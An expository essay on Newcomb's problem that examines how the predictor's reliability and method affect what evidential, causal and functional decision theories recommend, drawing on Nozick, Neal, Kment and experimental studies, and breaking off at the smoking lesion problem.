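# How the predictor's reliability and method change Newcomb-like problems, and whether it must simulate the agent

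## Newcomb's problem and what it leaves unsaid about the predictor

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. An agent picks between two options after someone else has predicted the pick and acted on the prediction. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 as a conflict between two principles of choice that most people accept. Philosophers have not reached a consensus on the answer after fifty-seven years of debate, according to Neal (2026) in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*.

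Many other cases, called Newcomb-like problems, share this structure. In each, the agent's choice correlates with something the agent cannot causally affect, so followers of rival decision theories choose differently. One example is a prisoner's dilemma (two suspects each decide whether to testify against the other) in which the other suspect is an identical twin who reasons the same way. In Newcomb's problem the correlation comes from a predictor, but most statements of the problem describe the predictor's accuracy and method in only a few words.

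### The boxes and the two arguments

A transparent box holds $1,000 (K), and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 (M) or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, the Predictor (called Omega or the Demon in some versions) forecasts the choice. It puts M in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent knows these rules but not the forecast. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that both boxes were opaque when Nozick first set out the problem; making the $1,000 box transparent only makes the problem easier to explain.

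| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The expected-value argument favours one-boxing. Let R be the Predictor's reliability, the probability that its forecast is correct given the agent's choice, and suppose that R is 0.9 for both choices. A one-boxer has a 0.9 chance of $1,000,000 and a 0.1 chance of nothing, which is worth $900,000. A two-boxer has a 0.1 chance of $1,001,000 and a 0.9 chance of $1,000, which is worth $101,000. A much lower reliability would still favour one-boxing. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner printed Nozick's 1974 survey of letters from *Scientific American* readers, and many of the one-boxers among them put the cut-off at .5005.

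Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, reports details that Nozick added to strengthen this argument. In the past, everyone who took only the opaque box got the million, and all the shrewd people who took both got only $1,000. A bystander could sensibly offer high odds that the next two-boxer will get only $1,000. If the payment were delayed, the two-boxer should offer the same bet.

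The dominance argument favours two-boxing. One option dominates another when it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000; if not, it brings $1,000 rather than nothing, so the agent gains $1,000 either way. Nozick sharpened this argument too, by imagining that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that a friend sitting behind it hopes the agent will take both boxes, whatever she sees inside.

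An obvious reply is that dominance depends on how the states are divided. Schmidtz and Wright lay out the same four payoffs under the headings "Predictor is correct" and "Predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then yields M or nothing, and two-boxing yields K or M + K, so neither option dominates. Perhaps dominance reasoning holds only where the probability of each state is the same whichever act the agent performs, which is not the case in Newcomb's problem.

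Nozick considered this restriction and rejected it with a case about heredity. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also tends to make its carriers scholarly. T did not have the gene. The man would somewhat rather go to graduate school than play professional baseball, but enrolling would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. Here too the probabilities vary with the act, yet dominance still seems the right guide. Nozick concluded that the test is whether the act *influences* the state, so he recommended taking both boxes.

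Nozick admitted that the example is imperfect, because the man's preference for scholarship should already reveal the tendency, so his decision adds little evidence. He also conceded, in the piece that Gardner printed, that a clear case does not settle a hard one just by resembling it. Anyone who draws the parallel must explain why the hard case feels harder, and that explanation must not be a reason to decide the two cases differently.

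The first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox included 89 for one-boxing, 37 for two-boxing and five that proposed some form of cheating. The other 17 writers objected to the set-up. Thirteen of them thought its conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four thought such a predictor could not exist without contradiction. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are unlikely to be a representative sample, and Nozick's own impression in 1969 was that people were almost evenly divided.

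### Four standards for the choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes this as choosing the act *a* that maximises E(U | A = *a*), where A is the act and U the resulting utility. The agent treats its choice as evidence about the state of the world, including parts that the choice cannot affect. If utility rises in proportion to money, as most authors assume for convenience, the $900,000 and $101,000 above are EDT's expected values for one-boxing and two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

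Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should perform the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Sjölander writes the quantity to maximise as E(U(*a*)), where U(*a*) is the utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to *a* and changed only what is causally downstream of it. The contents of the opaque box are not downstream, so the agent's probability *q* that the million is there is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth *q*M and two-boxing is worth *q*M + K, so two-boxing is worth K more for every value of *q*. An EDT agent instead uses a different *q* for each act.

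Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes that procedure. FDT is one of a family of logical decision theories, and the Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem* gives their shared rule: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." The agent's act and the Predictor's forecast then both depend on the same logical fact, the procedure's output. The box is full if that output is "one-box" and empty if it is "two-box", so an FDT agent one-boxes, provided that the forecast does depend on the output.

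The ex ante policy is the rule for choosing that an agent would rate highest before the situation arises. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) say that in the standard case the agent would have wanted to commit to one-boxing at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. But if the Demon made its forecast by reading the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent who considers a commitment at any later date will still prefer two-boxing, because the commitment comes too late to affect the forecast. Cooper and colleagues therefore judge policies by an evidential standard, on which following a policy counts as evidence about the forecast. Otherwise, the ex ante verdict would depend on when the agent considers committing and how the Demon makes its forecast.

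### What Nozick fixed and what remains open

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's reliability. His agent has "enormous confidence" in the being's ability to predict, knows of no wrong prediction about its own choices, and believes the coming prediction will almost certainly be right. He was more definite about time and, as Neal notes, explicitly excluded any backward influence of the choice on the prediction. He also granted, in a passage Craig quotes, that the puzzle disappears if the being looks into the future and sees the choice itself. In that case, he held, the being is no more likely to err than someone standing beside the agent, and the agent should take only the opaque box.

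Nozick imagined a being that examines the agent some time before the choice and applies a theory to what it finds. In the 1974 version, the being is a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology, although Nozick allowed readers to imagine God instead. If the prediction comes from such an examination, the agent's earlier state helps explain both the prediction and the choice, but the choice does not help explain the prediction. Nozick's last stipulation is that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to base the choice on a random event, such as a coin flip.

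Later authors specify the reliability differently. Schmidtz and Wright use 90 per cent, Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* supposes 67 earlier experiments without an error, and Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2010) begins with a perfect algorithm. Even a precise overall success rate does not supply the probability of the forecast given the choice, which the expected-value argument needs. If ninety-nine of a hundred agents two-box and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody, it is right 99 times in 100 but wrong about the only one-boxer, who gets nothing. The probability of the choice given the forecast is not enough either, as the philosopher Isaac Levi showed. Neal removes the ambiguity by requiring the same R for people who take one box and people who take two.

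Wolpert and Benford argue that the whole conflict arises because the problem is incompletely described. Write *y* for the choice and *g* for the forecast. The one-boxer assumes that the Predictor's algorithm fixes P(*g* | *y*), the probability of each forecast given each choice, and that the agent sets P(*y*). The two-boxer, as they reconstruct the reasoning, assumes that choice and forecast are independent, so that their joint probability is P(*y*)P(*g*). These assumptions are incompatible, and on their view specifying which one holds removes the paradox. Neal replies that assuming independence discards the problem's defining feature, since a forecast independent of the choice shows no skill. Two-boxers also do not need independence. CDT requires only that the choice not cause the forecast, and the two can still correlate, as the disease and the career do in Nozick's heredity case. Neal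 has the better argument, but the exchange leaves open what kind of process produces the correlation.

Neal's participants know R and may know something about the Predictor's method, but he also requires that nothing they know about themselves change their estimate of the probability that the forecast is correct, given either choice. Knowing the method can break this requirement. If the Predictor went only by age, an agent that knew this rule and its own age could work out the forecast before choosing, and R would no longer be its probability that the forecast is correct given its choice.

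The timing of the prediction raises a similar difficulty. Some of Gardner's correspondents said they would try to settle on one box if the prediction came after they had begun to think about the problem, and a few hoped to switch to both boxes at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the Predictor. Neal rules this strategy out by giving participants ample time to deliberate after the contents of the boxes are fixed, and by letting them abandon any view they held before.

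In the standard problem, the agent cannot see the forecast or look into the opaque box; only Nozick's friend on the far side can. This condition affects some people's answers. Schmidtz and Wright would take one box if all they knew for sure was the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, but would take both if the opaque box became transparent.

Other versions drop Nozick's stipulation about chance. Leslie (1991) describes an agent who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as possible at the last moment, and has found every prediction correct. Nozick's being only has to foresee that the agent will use a coin, but Leslie's professor must also foresee how the coin lands, or the result of whatever else the agent uses to randomise.

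Nozick describes a being that examines people and applies a theory. At least three methods of prediction fit this description, and they require different things of the Predictor.

| Method | What the Predictor does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Forecasts the choice from traits such as age, history or test results | Traits that the Predictor can observe beforehand correlate with the choices people make after deliberating |
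| Simulation | Runs a process that reproduces the agent's deliberation step by step and reads off the choice | The Predictor can capture the agent and its circumstances in enough detail for the copy to decide as the agent will |
| Reasoning about the decision procedure | Works out what the agent's procedure must output without running through every step | The choice follows from a procedure that the Predictor knows and can analyse |

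## How reliable the predictor has to be

EDT recommends one-boxing even when the Predictor does only slightly better than a coin flip. Suppose that the Predictor forecasts both choices with reliability R. A one-boxer then has a probability R of finding the million, so one-boxing has an expected value of R × M. A two-boxer always gets K, and also gets M if the Predictor wrongly expected one-boxing, so two-boxing has an expected value of K + (1 − R) × M. One-boxing comes out ahead when

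R × M > K + (1 − R) × M, which simplifies to R > 1/2 + K/(2M).

When M is $1,000,000 and K is $1,000, the threshold is 0.5005. Many of Nozick's one-boxing correspondents gave this cut-off. Some authors use a smaller prize, perhaps because utility is then more plausibly proportional to money. Neal notes that if M is ten times K, the threshold rises to 0.55. EDT's figures for the standard sums are as follows.

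| R | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

CDT recommends two-boxing in every row, because it uses the same probability *q* that the million is there for both acts, so two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more. The Predictor's reliability R can change *q*, but not this difference. If the agent thinks that it will one-box with probability *p*, then *q* = *p*R + (1 − *p*)(1 − R). With R at 0.9 and *p* at 0.5, *q* is 0.5, and CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. If *p* is 0.9 instead, *q* is 0.82 and the values are $820,000 and $821,000.

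The two theories therefore conflict at any reliability above 0.5005. Nozick nevertheless thought it "crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct", and guessed that at a reliability of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this. He points out that several later authors are content with 90 per cent, and that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who use 95 per cent, defend one-boxing because it has the better average return. That argument applies equally at 51 per cent, where one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000. Anyone who accepts it at 95 per cent but not at 51 per cent must be relying on something besides average returns.

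### Unequal accuracies and overall success rates

A Predictor may be better at recognising one kind of chooser than the other. Let *r*₁ be the probability that it forecasts correctly given that the agent one-boxes, and *r*₂ the same probability given that the agent two-boxes. One-boxing is now worth *r*₁M and two-boxing K + (1 − *r*₂)M, so EDT one-boxes when

*r*₁ + *r*₂ > 1 + K/M.

For the standard payoffs the right-hand side is 1.001, so the million has to be more than a tenth of a percentage point more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. A Predictor can meet this condition even if it is bad at recognising one of the two types of agent. If it recognises only 20 per cent of one-boxers but 90 per cent of two-boxers, the two rates add up to 1.1, and EDT still prefers one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $200,000 against $101,000 for two-boxing.

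The formula also shows that a single overall success rate does not determine what EDT recommends. If a share *s* of people one-box, the overall rate is *s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₂. When only 1 per cent one-box, a Predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 99 per cent of the time, with an *r*₁ of 0 and an *r*₂ of 1. A Predictor that recognises 99 per cent of each group has the same overall rate. EDT favours two-boxing by $1,000 against the first Predictor and one-boxing by $979,000 against the second. According to Neal, Levi concluded in 1975 that the problem therefore has no determinate solution as stated. Neal avoids the difficulty by requiring equal accuracy for both groups, which seems the natural reading of the story but adds to the words "almost always right".

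In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford hold that one-boxers and two-boxers start from incompatible probabilities, and conclude that the Predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. They add that nothing would change if the algorithm produced its "prediction" after the choice.

But the independence they attribute to the two-boxer limits the Predictor's accuracy. If the forecast is independent of the choice, *r*₁ is the probability that the Predictor forecasts one-boxing and *r*₂ the probability that it forecasts two-boxing. These add up to 1, which is below the threshold, so EDT also recommends two-boxing. This supports Neal's reply that such a forecast shows no skill. Accuracy is relevant after all, because it determines whether EDT and CDT disagree.

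### Whether the figure holds for this agent

The Predictor's record describes people in general, but an agent has to decide using everything it knows about itself. The philosopher Ellery Eells distinguished beliefs about a randomly selected participant from beliefs about the particular person deliberating, and only the second kind belong in the calculation. Neal's condition on what participants know about themselves in effect requires the two kinds of belief to agree, at least very nearly. This self-knowledge includes how the agent's deliberation has gone so far.

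A story in *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hefer and Viger, 2019) shows how this can go wrong. A game-show oracle called Cassandra is right 99 per cent of the time. The first contestant, a working parent, takes one box and wins the million. The second, a graduate student in philosophy, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. She mentions that Cassandra's only question to her was whether she studied philosophy.

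Viger and colleagues favour one-boxing and seem to be making fun of the student, but Neal thinks she chose correctly even in their version of the story. Her classmates scoff at the first contestant, so she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can infer that Cassandra predicted she would do the same and left the opaque box empty, whatever she now does. Her probability that the forecast is correct is therefore close to 0 if she one-boxes (*r*₁) and close to 1 if she two-boxes (*r*₂), and EDT agrees with CDT that she should take the extra $1,000. The 99 per cent figure may be true of Cassandra's record, but it is not this student's *r*₁.

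Neal then changes the story so that the student has just begun her degree and has not heard what her classmates think. If she regards herself as typical, her inclination is evidence of theirs, and so of what Cassandra forecast. Cassandra's 99 per cent accuracy might then apply to her. It would again not apply if she had been a military intelligence officer and thought that this set her apart, because Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers.

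Very high reliability leaves less room for such exceptions. If the Predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, an agent can suppose that it has some trait, shared by fewer than a tenth of people, that makes the Predictor's success with everyone else irrelevant. At 99.99 per cent, the agent would have to belong to a special 0.01 per cent. If the Predictor is wrong half the time about some group, that group can include at most 20 per cent of people when the overall error rate is 10 per cent, and at most 0.02 per cent when it is 0.01 per cent. This may be partly why Nozick wanted a Predictor that is almost certain to be right, even though EDT's threshold is so low. Neal argues that a moderately reliable Predictor can also meet the requirement, provided that participants know the right amount about its method.

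### Agents that toss a coin

A predictor's high overall reliability does not guarantee that the same figure holds for the individual agent. Neal gives an example in which everyone uses a randomising device to choose. Half the participants have a device that makes them one-box with probability 0.8, and the other half have one that makes them one-box with probability 0.2. The Predictor cannot foresee any device's outcome, but it can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second. The first group contains 80 per cent of those who one-box, and the second contains 80 per cent of those who two-box, so the Predictor has a reliability of 0.8 for both choices.

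An agent that has settled on the 0.8 device can work out that the Predictor expected one-boxing. The forecast is therefore certain to be correct if the agent one-boxes and certain to be wrong if it two-boxes, so *r*₁ is 1 and *r*₂ is 0. They add up to 1, as they did for the philosophy student, and EDT no longer favours one-boxing. The agent knows that the million is in the box and that taking both boxes would bring $1,001,000. The result would be the same if the two probabilities were 0.9999 and 0.0001. The Predictor would then be right almost every time, but every agent that knew how it worked could still infer the forecast about itself.

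Part of the requirement still holds, because before the device produces its result, the agent's probability that the forecast will be correct is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, which equals R. Neal proposes this weaker condition for cases in which agents can randomise unpredictably. It is not enough for the usual EDT calculation, which needs a separate probability for each choice.

Nozick's stipulation about random choices excludes such cases. Neal finds it unmotivated, since people commonly use random strategies in games, and he compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. He also points out that an agent can make its choice effectively random without a coin. It might decide to take one box if the digits of its phone number have an even sum, which few people know before they add them up. A Predictor that could follow the agent's thoughts in detail might foresee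 the result. In the standard problem the agent has little reason to randomise, because each of the two main arguments supports a single act. Randomising may help, however, against a Predictor that relies on several imperfect simulations.

Neal reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different way to include randomising agents. The Predictor forecasts the probability *p* that the agent will one-box, then puts the million in the box with that probability. If the forecast is right, the agent can expect *p*M from the opaque box and (1 − *p*)K from the transparent one. The total, K + *p*(M − K), rises from $1,000 at *p* = 0 to $1,000,000 at *p* = 1, so an EDT agent choosing *p* will choose 1. A CDT agent treats the probability of the million as fixed and its choice as affecting only (1 − *p*)K, so it chooses 0.

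The disagreement is the same as in Newcomb's original problem, even though the Predictor may match the agent's final act no more often than chance. The contents of the box match the act with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is one half when *p* is one half. EDT's verdict here depends on how closely the Predictor tracks *p*, the quantity the agent chooses, and how often it guesses the final act correctly can be a poor measure of that.

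### A Predictor that is certain to be right

If R is 1, two of the four outcomes in the usual table seem to disappear, because a one-boxer never finds an empty box and a two-boxer never finds a full one. The agent then appears to choose between $1,000,000 and $1,000. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), a game theory paper, presents the one-boxer's reasoning this way.

Two-boxers can grant that R is 1, and so that two of the outcomes never occur, without giving up dominance. A one-boxer who has won the million can still say, "If I had taken both boxes, I would have had $1,001,000." The Predictor would have been wrong in that case, but its being right about the actual choice does not settle what would have been in the box had the agent chosen differently. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) traces the dispute to this point. Its "one-boxer" assumption is that the prediction would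 have been different if the choice had been different. Its "two-boxer" assumption, which standard game theory makes, is that the past would have been the same whatever the agent chose. Two-boxers would have to give up dominance only if the Predictor were guaranteed to be right about the choices the agent might have made as well as the one it did make.

Some two-boxers have nevertheless felt that certainty is a special case. Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) that this is irrational and attributes it to a well-documented cognitive illusion. He calls a predictor infallible if its actual prediction is certain to be correct, whether or not it would have been correct had the agent chosen otherwise. The expected values support him. If R rises from 0.999999 to 1, EDT's advantage for one-boxing grows by only two dollars, from $998,998 to $999,000. CDT's advantage for two-boxing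 stays at $1,000, so neither theory gives an agent a reason to switch when R reaches 1.

Other authors set the perfect Predictor aside. Neal does not see how one could exist in the real world, or how a participant could be absolutely certain of facing one. He reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought it pointless to ask what an agent should do if its earlier character already determines its choice, though Mackie softened this view for cases in which the determination is not rigid. Mackie's worry is about what determines the agent's choice, and it can arise even with a Predictor that sometimes makes mistakes.

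### Believing that the choice is predetermined

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* argues that the agent's belief that its act is predetermined changes the verdict, whether or not the agent is certain that the Predictor is right. The argument starts from a bet that Ahmed devised. An agent is certain that determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. It must decide whether to raise its arm. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature make it inevitable that the agent will not raise its arm.

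| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Do not raise it | $1 | −$10 |

The agent cannot affect the past or the laws, and raising its arm pays $9 more whether or not P is true. Dominance and the usual versions of CDT therefore recommend raising it. But an agent that raises its arm can be certain that P is false and that it will lose $1, while an agent that keeps its arm down can be certain of winning $1. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that the agent should keep its arm down. Anyone who agrees has to give up the general principle that one should choose the dominant act whenever one's choice does not influence the state.

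On Kment's own theory, an agent should hold fixed whatever its decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, and assess each option on the assumption that the option is compatible with those facts. If the agent is certain that nothing beforehand determines its choice, both options are compatible with the past, so the assumption adds no information and the theory gives the same result as CDT. If the agent is certain that the past determines its choice, one-boxing is compatible with the past only if the agent will in fact one-box. Assuming that one-boxing is compatible then means assuming that the agent one-boxes, so the theory gives the same result as EDT. An agent that is unsure about determinism takes a weighted average of the two assessments.

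On Kment's view, an agent certain of determinism should one-box in Newcomb's problem even if the Predictor is right only 90 per cent of the time, while an agent certain that nothing determines its choice should two-box however reliable the Predictor is. Kment holds that dominance reasoning is valid only where each state has the same probability whichever option is assumed to be open, so in Newcomb's problem it is valid for the second agent but not the first.

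The obvious objection is that the verdict now changes abruptly. Suppose the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the million is in the box. If the agent believes that the past gives one of its options a chance of 0.9999 but doesn't settle its choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Raising that chance to 0.999999 changes neither value. But once the agent is certain that the past settles its choice, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

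Kment replies that the relevant probabilities jump as well. When the agent becomes certain of determinism, the assumption that one-boxing is compatible with the past gives the million a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5. This explains how the theory produces the jump, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who finds it incredible that so much should depend on the difference between a chance of 0.9999 and a chance of 1.

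Suppose that an agent who is unsure about determinism thinks its two options equally likely, and that the figures above hold whether or not determinism is true. Kment's averaging rule then favours one-boxing when 979,000*w* exceeds 1,000(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight given to the evidential assessment. This happens once *w* passes about 0.001. An agent whose credence in determinism is *d* gives the evidential assessment a weight of *d*/(2 − *d*), so a credence of roughly 0.2 per cent is enough. Under these assumptions, the rule would recommend two-boxing, as CDT does, only to people who are almost certain that determinism is false. Two-boxers who reach their answer without any view about determinism may take that as a reason to reject Kment's theory, but they would then need another account of the arm-raising bet.

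### How people respond

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested the problem on participants in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). In an earlier experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson, 17 of 19 people took one box, but some may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. To discourage this idea, Shafir and Tversky replaced the mysterious being with a fictitious computer program that predicted choices from an existing database. Of their 40 participants, 26 (65 per cent) still took one box. Shafir and Tversky thought there are no grounds for one-boxing without backward causation, and attributed the result to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they could influence the prediction without believing that they can. A follower of EDT would reject that diagnosis, since under EDT the correlation between choice and prediction is a sufficient reason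 to take one box.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* also reports two original experiments, in which the majorities went in opposite directions. In the first, 84 of 99 participants refused the $1,000, which is equivalent to one-boxing. In the second, 61 of 92 took it. The Predictor's reliability cannot explain the reversal, because both groups read about the same machine, which had made two million predictions without an error.

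Three other things changed between the experiments. The second description added that the machine gathers its information before the contestant arrives. Participants then answered four comprehension questions instead of two, so they also had to work out what they would receive if the machine was wrong. The authors also recruited the second group through a different website. They suspect that the extra questions mattered most, since Shafir and Tversky had also described an ordinary method of prediction and still found a majority for one box. The design cannot separate the effects of the three changes. In each experiment, the authors also excluded about 70 per cent of participants, mostly for not following instructions or for failing attention checks or comprehension questions.

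Answers to a further question in the second experiment suggest that many two-boxers did not fully trust the machine's record. Participants imagined waking the next morning with no memory of their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to discover they had made. A follower of CDT who trusted the record should hope to have refused the $1,000, because almost everyone who refuses it has a million in the bank. Only 5 of the 61 two-boxers gave that answer. Some of the others may have misunderstood the question or wanted to approve of their own decision. But if they doubted that the machine's success applied to them, their choice is weak evidence about what people would do when they fully accept a high value of R.

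None of this tests Nozick's guess directly, since how people choose when facing a machine with a perfect record doesn't show how they would choose at a reliability of 0.6. The closest evidence is still the cut-off of 0.5005 in his own correspondence, which implies that many of the one-boxers who wrote to him would also have taken one box at 0.6.

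## Prediction from statistics about people like the agent

A Predictor needs no extraordinary powers to beat EDT's threshold of 0.5005. Most habits and preferences are more common in some groups of people than in others, and the tendency to one-box probably is too. A Predictor that knew how often people in each group one-box could forecast a stranger's choice much as an insurer estimates a stranger's risk of a car accident. Neal works out how someone could do this with present-day technology. He is partly answering the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who challenged critics of EDT to describe in full a Newcomb-like problem in which a rational agent would have the required probabilities.

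### How the Predictor makes its forecasts

The Predictor first sorts people into categories by facts it can observe. Neal suggests four yes-or-no attributes: whether people were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These make 16 categories. The attributes need not influence the choice to help predict it. Height probably has little effect on how people reason about the boxes, but shorter people are more often women, and men and women may one-box at different rates.

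For each category *i*, the Predictor needs the share *w*ᵢ of the population that belongs to it and the share *q*ᵢ of its members who would one-box. It can find *w*ᵢ by counting a sample, but finding *q*ᵢ takes deception, because what people say they would do in a hypothetical case may differ from what they would do for real money. The Predictor convinces a sample of people that they face a genuine Newcomb's problem with a Predictor of reliability R, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past participants, and observes what they choose. If forecasts based on the resulting rates would be less accurate than R, it tries again with new people and a lower R.

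Neal expects this search to end at some R above the threshold, but grants that it might not. People who hear that R is 0.7 might behave in a way that limits the predictor's accuracy to 0.65, people who hear 0.65 might limit it to 0.6, and so on down to 0.5.

A Predictor that forecasts whatever most people in the agent's category do is usually better at recognising either one-boxers or two-boxers than the other group. In Neal's main example, 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent would one-box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a category in which 55 per cent would.

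| Share of the population | Would one-box | Would two-box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large category | 4% | 76% | 80% |
| Small category | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Everyone | 15% | 85% | 100% |

A Predictor that follows the majority forecasts two-boxing for the large category and one-boxing for the small one. It is right about 11/15 of the one-boxers (73.3 per cent) and 76/85 of the two-boxers (89.4 per cent). To make the two rates equal, it has to randomise some of its forecasts. If it forecasts one-boxing for members of category *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers are

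*r*₁ = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

*r*₂ = Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *q*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ / Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ

The highest accuracy the predictor can reach for both one-boxers and two-boxers is 0.770. It reaches this accuracy by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the large category. The random forecasts correctly identify some one-boxers in the large category, which raises *r*₁ from 0.733 to 0.770, but they also misclassify some two-boxers, which lowers *r*₂ from 0.894 to 0.770.

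Being equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers can require forecasts that look perverse. Suppose that one person in ten belongs to a category in which 40 per cent one-box, and that nobody outside it one-boxes. The Predictor then achieves the highest possible R, 0.941, by forecasting one-boxing for 94.1 per cent of that category, even though most of its members two-box.

More attributes should allow better forecasts, but twenty yes-or-no attributes make more than a million categories, too many for the Predictor to estimate the rate of one-boxing in each by counting. Neal suggests a statistical model that assumes the attributes interact only in pairs. The Predictor could then group people by their estimated chance of one-boxing and measure the actual rate in each group with a fresh sample, so these rates would be reliable even if the model's assumptions were wrong.

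### What the agent must not know

Whether EDT and CDT disagree about this Predictor depends on what the agent knows. Suppose the agent knows its category and the probability that the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for that category. The Predictor's randomising does not depend on anything the agent does, so the agent's choice gives no further evidence about what is in the box. Whatever the agent chooses, the million is there with probability 0.139 in the large category and with certainty in the small one. The average winnings, to the nearest thousand dollars, are as follows.

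| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Large category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers do better in each category but much worse overall, because the box is always full in the small category, which contains 73 per cent of one-boxers but only 11 per cent of two-boxers. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. An agent that knows its category should use the row for that category, and EDT then recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

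If the agent does not know its category, its choice is evidence about which one it is in. Before choosing, it has a 20 per cent chance of being in the small category. One-boxing raises this to 73 per cent and two-boxing lowers it to 11 per cent, so the probability of finding the million is 0.770 if the agent one-boxes and 0.230 if it two-boxes. EDT now uses the bottom row and recommends one-boxing, even if the agent knows every *w*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ. Most people know their age and height, but many do not know their brain volume or which variants of a gene they carry.

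An agent may also know its category without knowing how people in it choose. Neal models an agent that starts by considering every one-boxing rate equally likely, then rules out combinations of rates that are incompatible with an R of 0.7. If there are two categories of equal size, nothing distinguishes them, so the agent should still assign a probability of 0.7 to the forecast being correct. If the categories contain 80 and 20 per cent of people, that probability should be 0.717 for an agent in the larger category and 0.631 for an agent in the smaller one.

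Stronger opinions about the categories can move these figures much further. With one set of prior beliefs that Neal tries, an agent in the smaller category should give the forecast a 0.769 probability of being correct if it one-boxes but only 0.287 if it two-boxes. This badly violates his condition that both figures equal R. But EDT favours one-boxing whenever the two figures add up to more than 1.001, and here they add up to 1.056, which gives one-boxing a $55,000 advantage. His condition is therefore stricter than necessary to make EDT and CDT disagree.

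Real agents also know many things about themselves that the Predictor does not, which may include having read Nozick's paper or developed a headache while deliberating. In one of Neal's calculations, an agent that knows it belongs to a group the Predictor doesn't know about, containing 20 per cent of people, should put the forecast's reliability at 0.562 instead of 0.7. Nobody could repeat this calculation for everything they know about themselves. An agent that thinks of an unusually clever argument for two-boxing might reasonably doubt that the Predictor allowed for it. The Predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its categories secret or making them very narrow. Neal leaves open whether anyone could meet his condition in practice, and says that his argument needs only a case that is easy to imagine without fantastic elements.

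The philosophy student who faced Cassandra does not meet the condition, because she knows both her category and how its members usually choose. Neal compares her to someone playing with two transparent boxes.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

In this scheme, the choice and the forecast correlate because they have common causes. Whatever leads people in a category to choose alike also produced the statistics that the Predictor relies on. Philosophers usually discuss such correlations using the smoking lesion problem, a relative of Nozick's heredity case. In that problem, Susan believes that smoking correlates strongly with lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she gets cancer, but she cares far more about avoiding it. Nearly everyone thinks that she should smoke.

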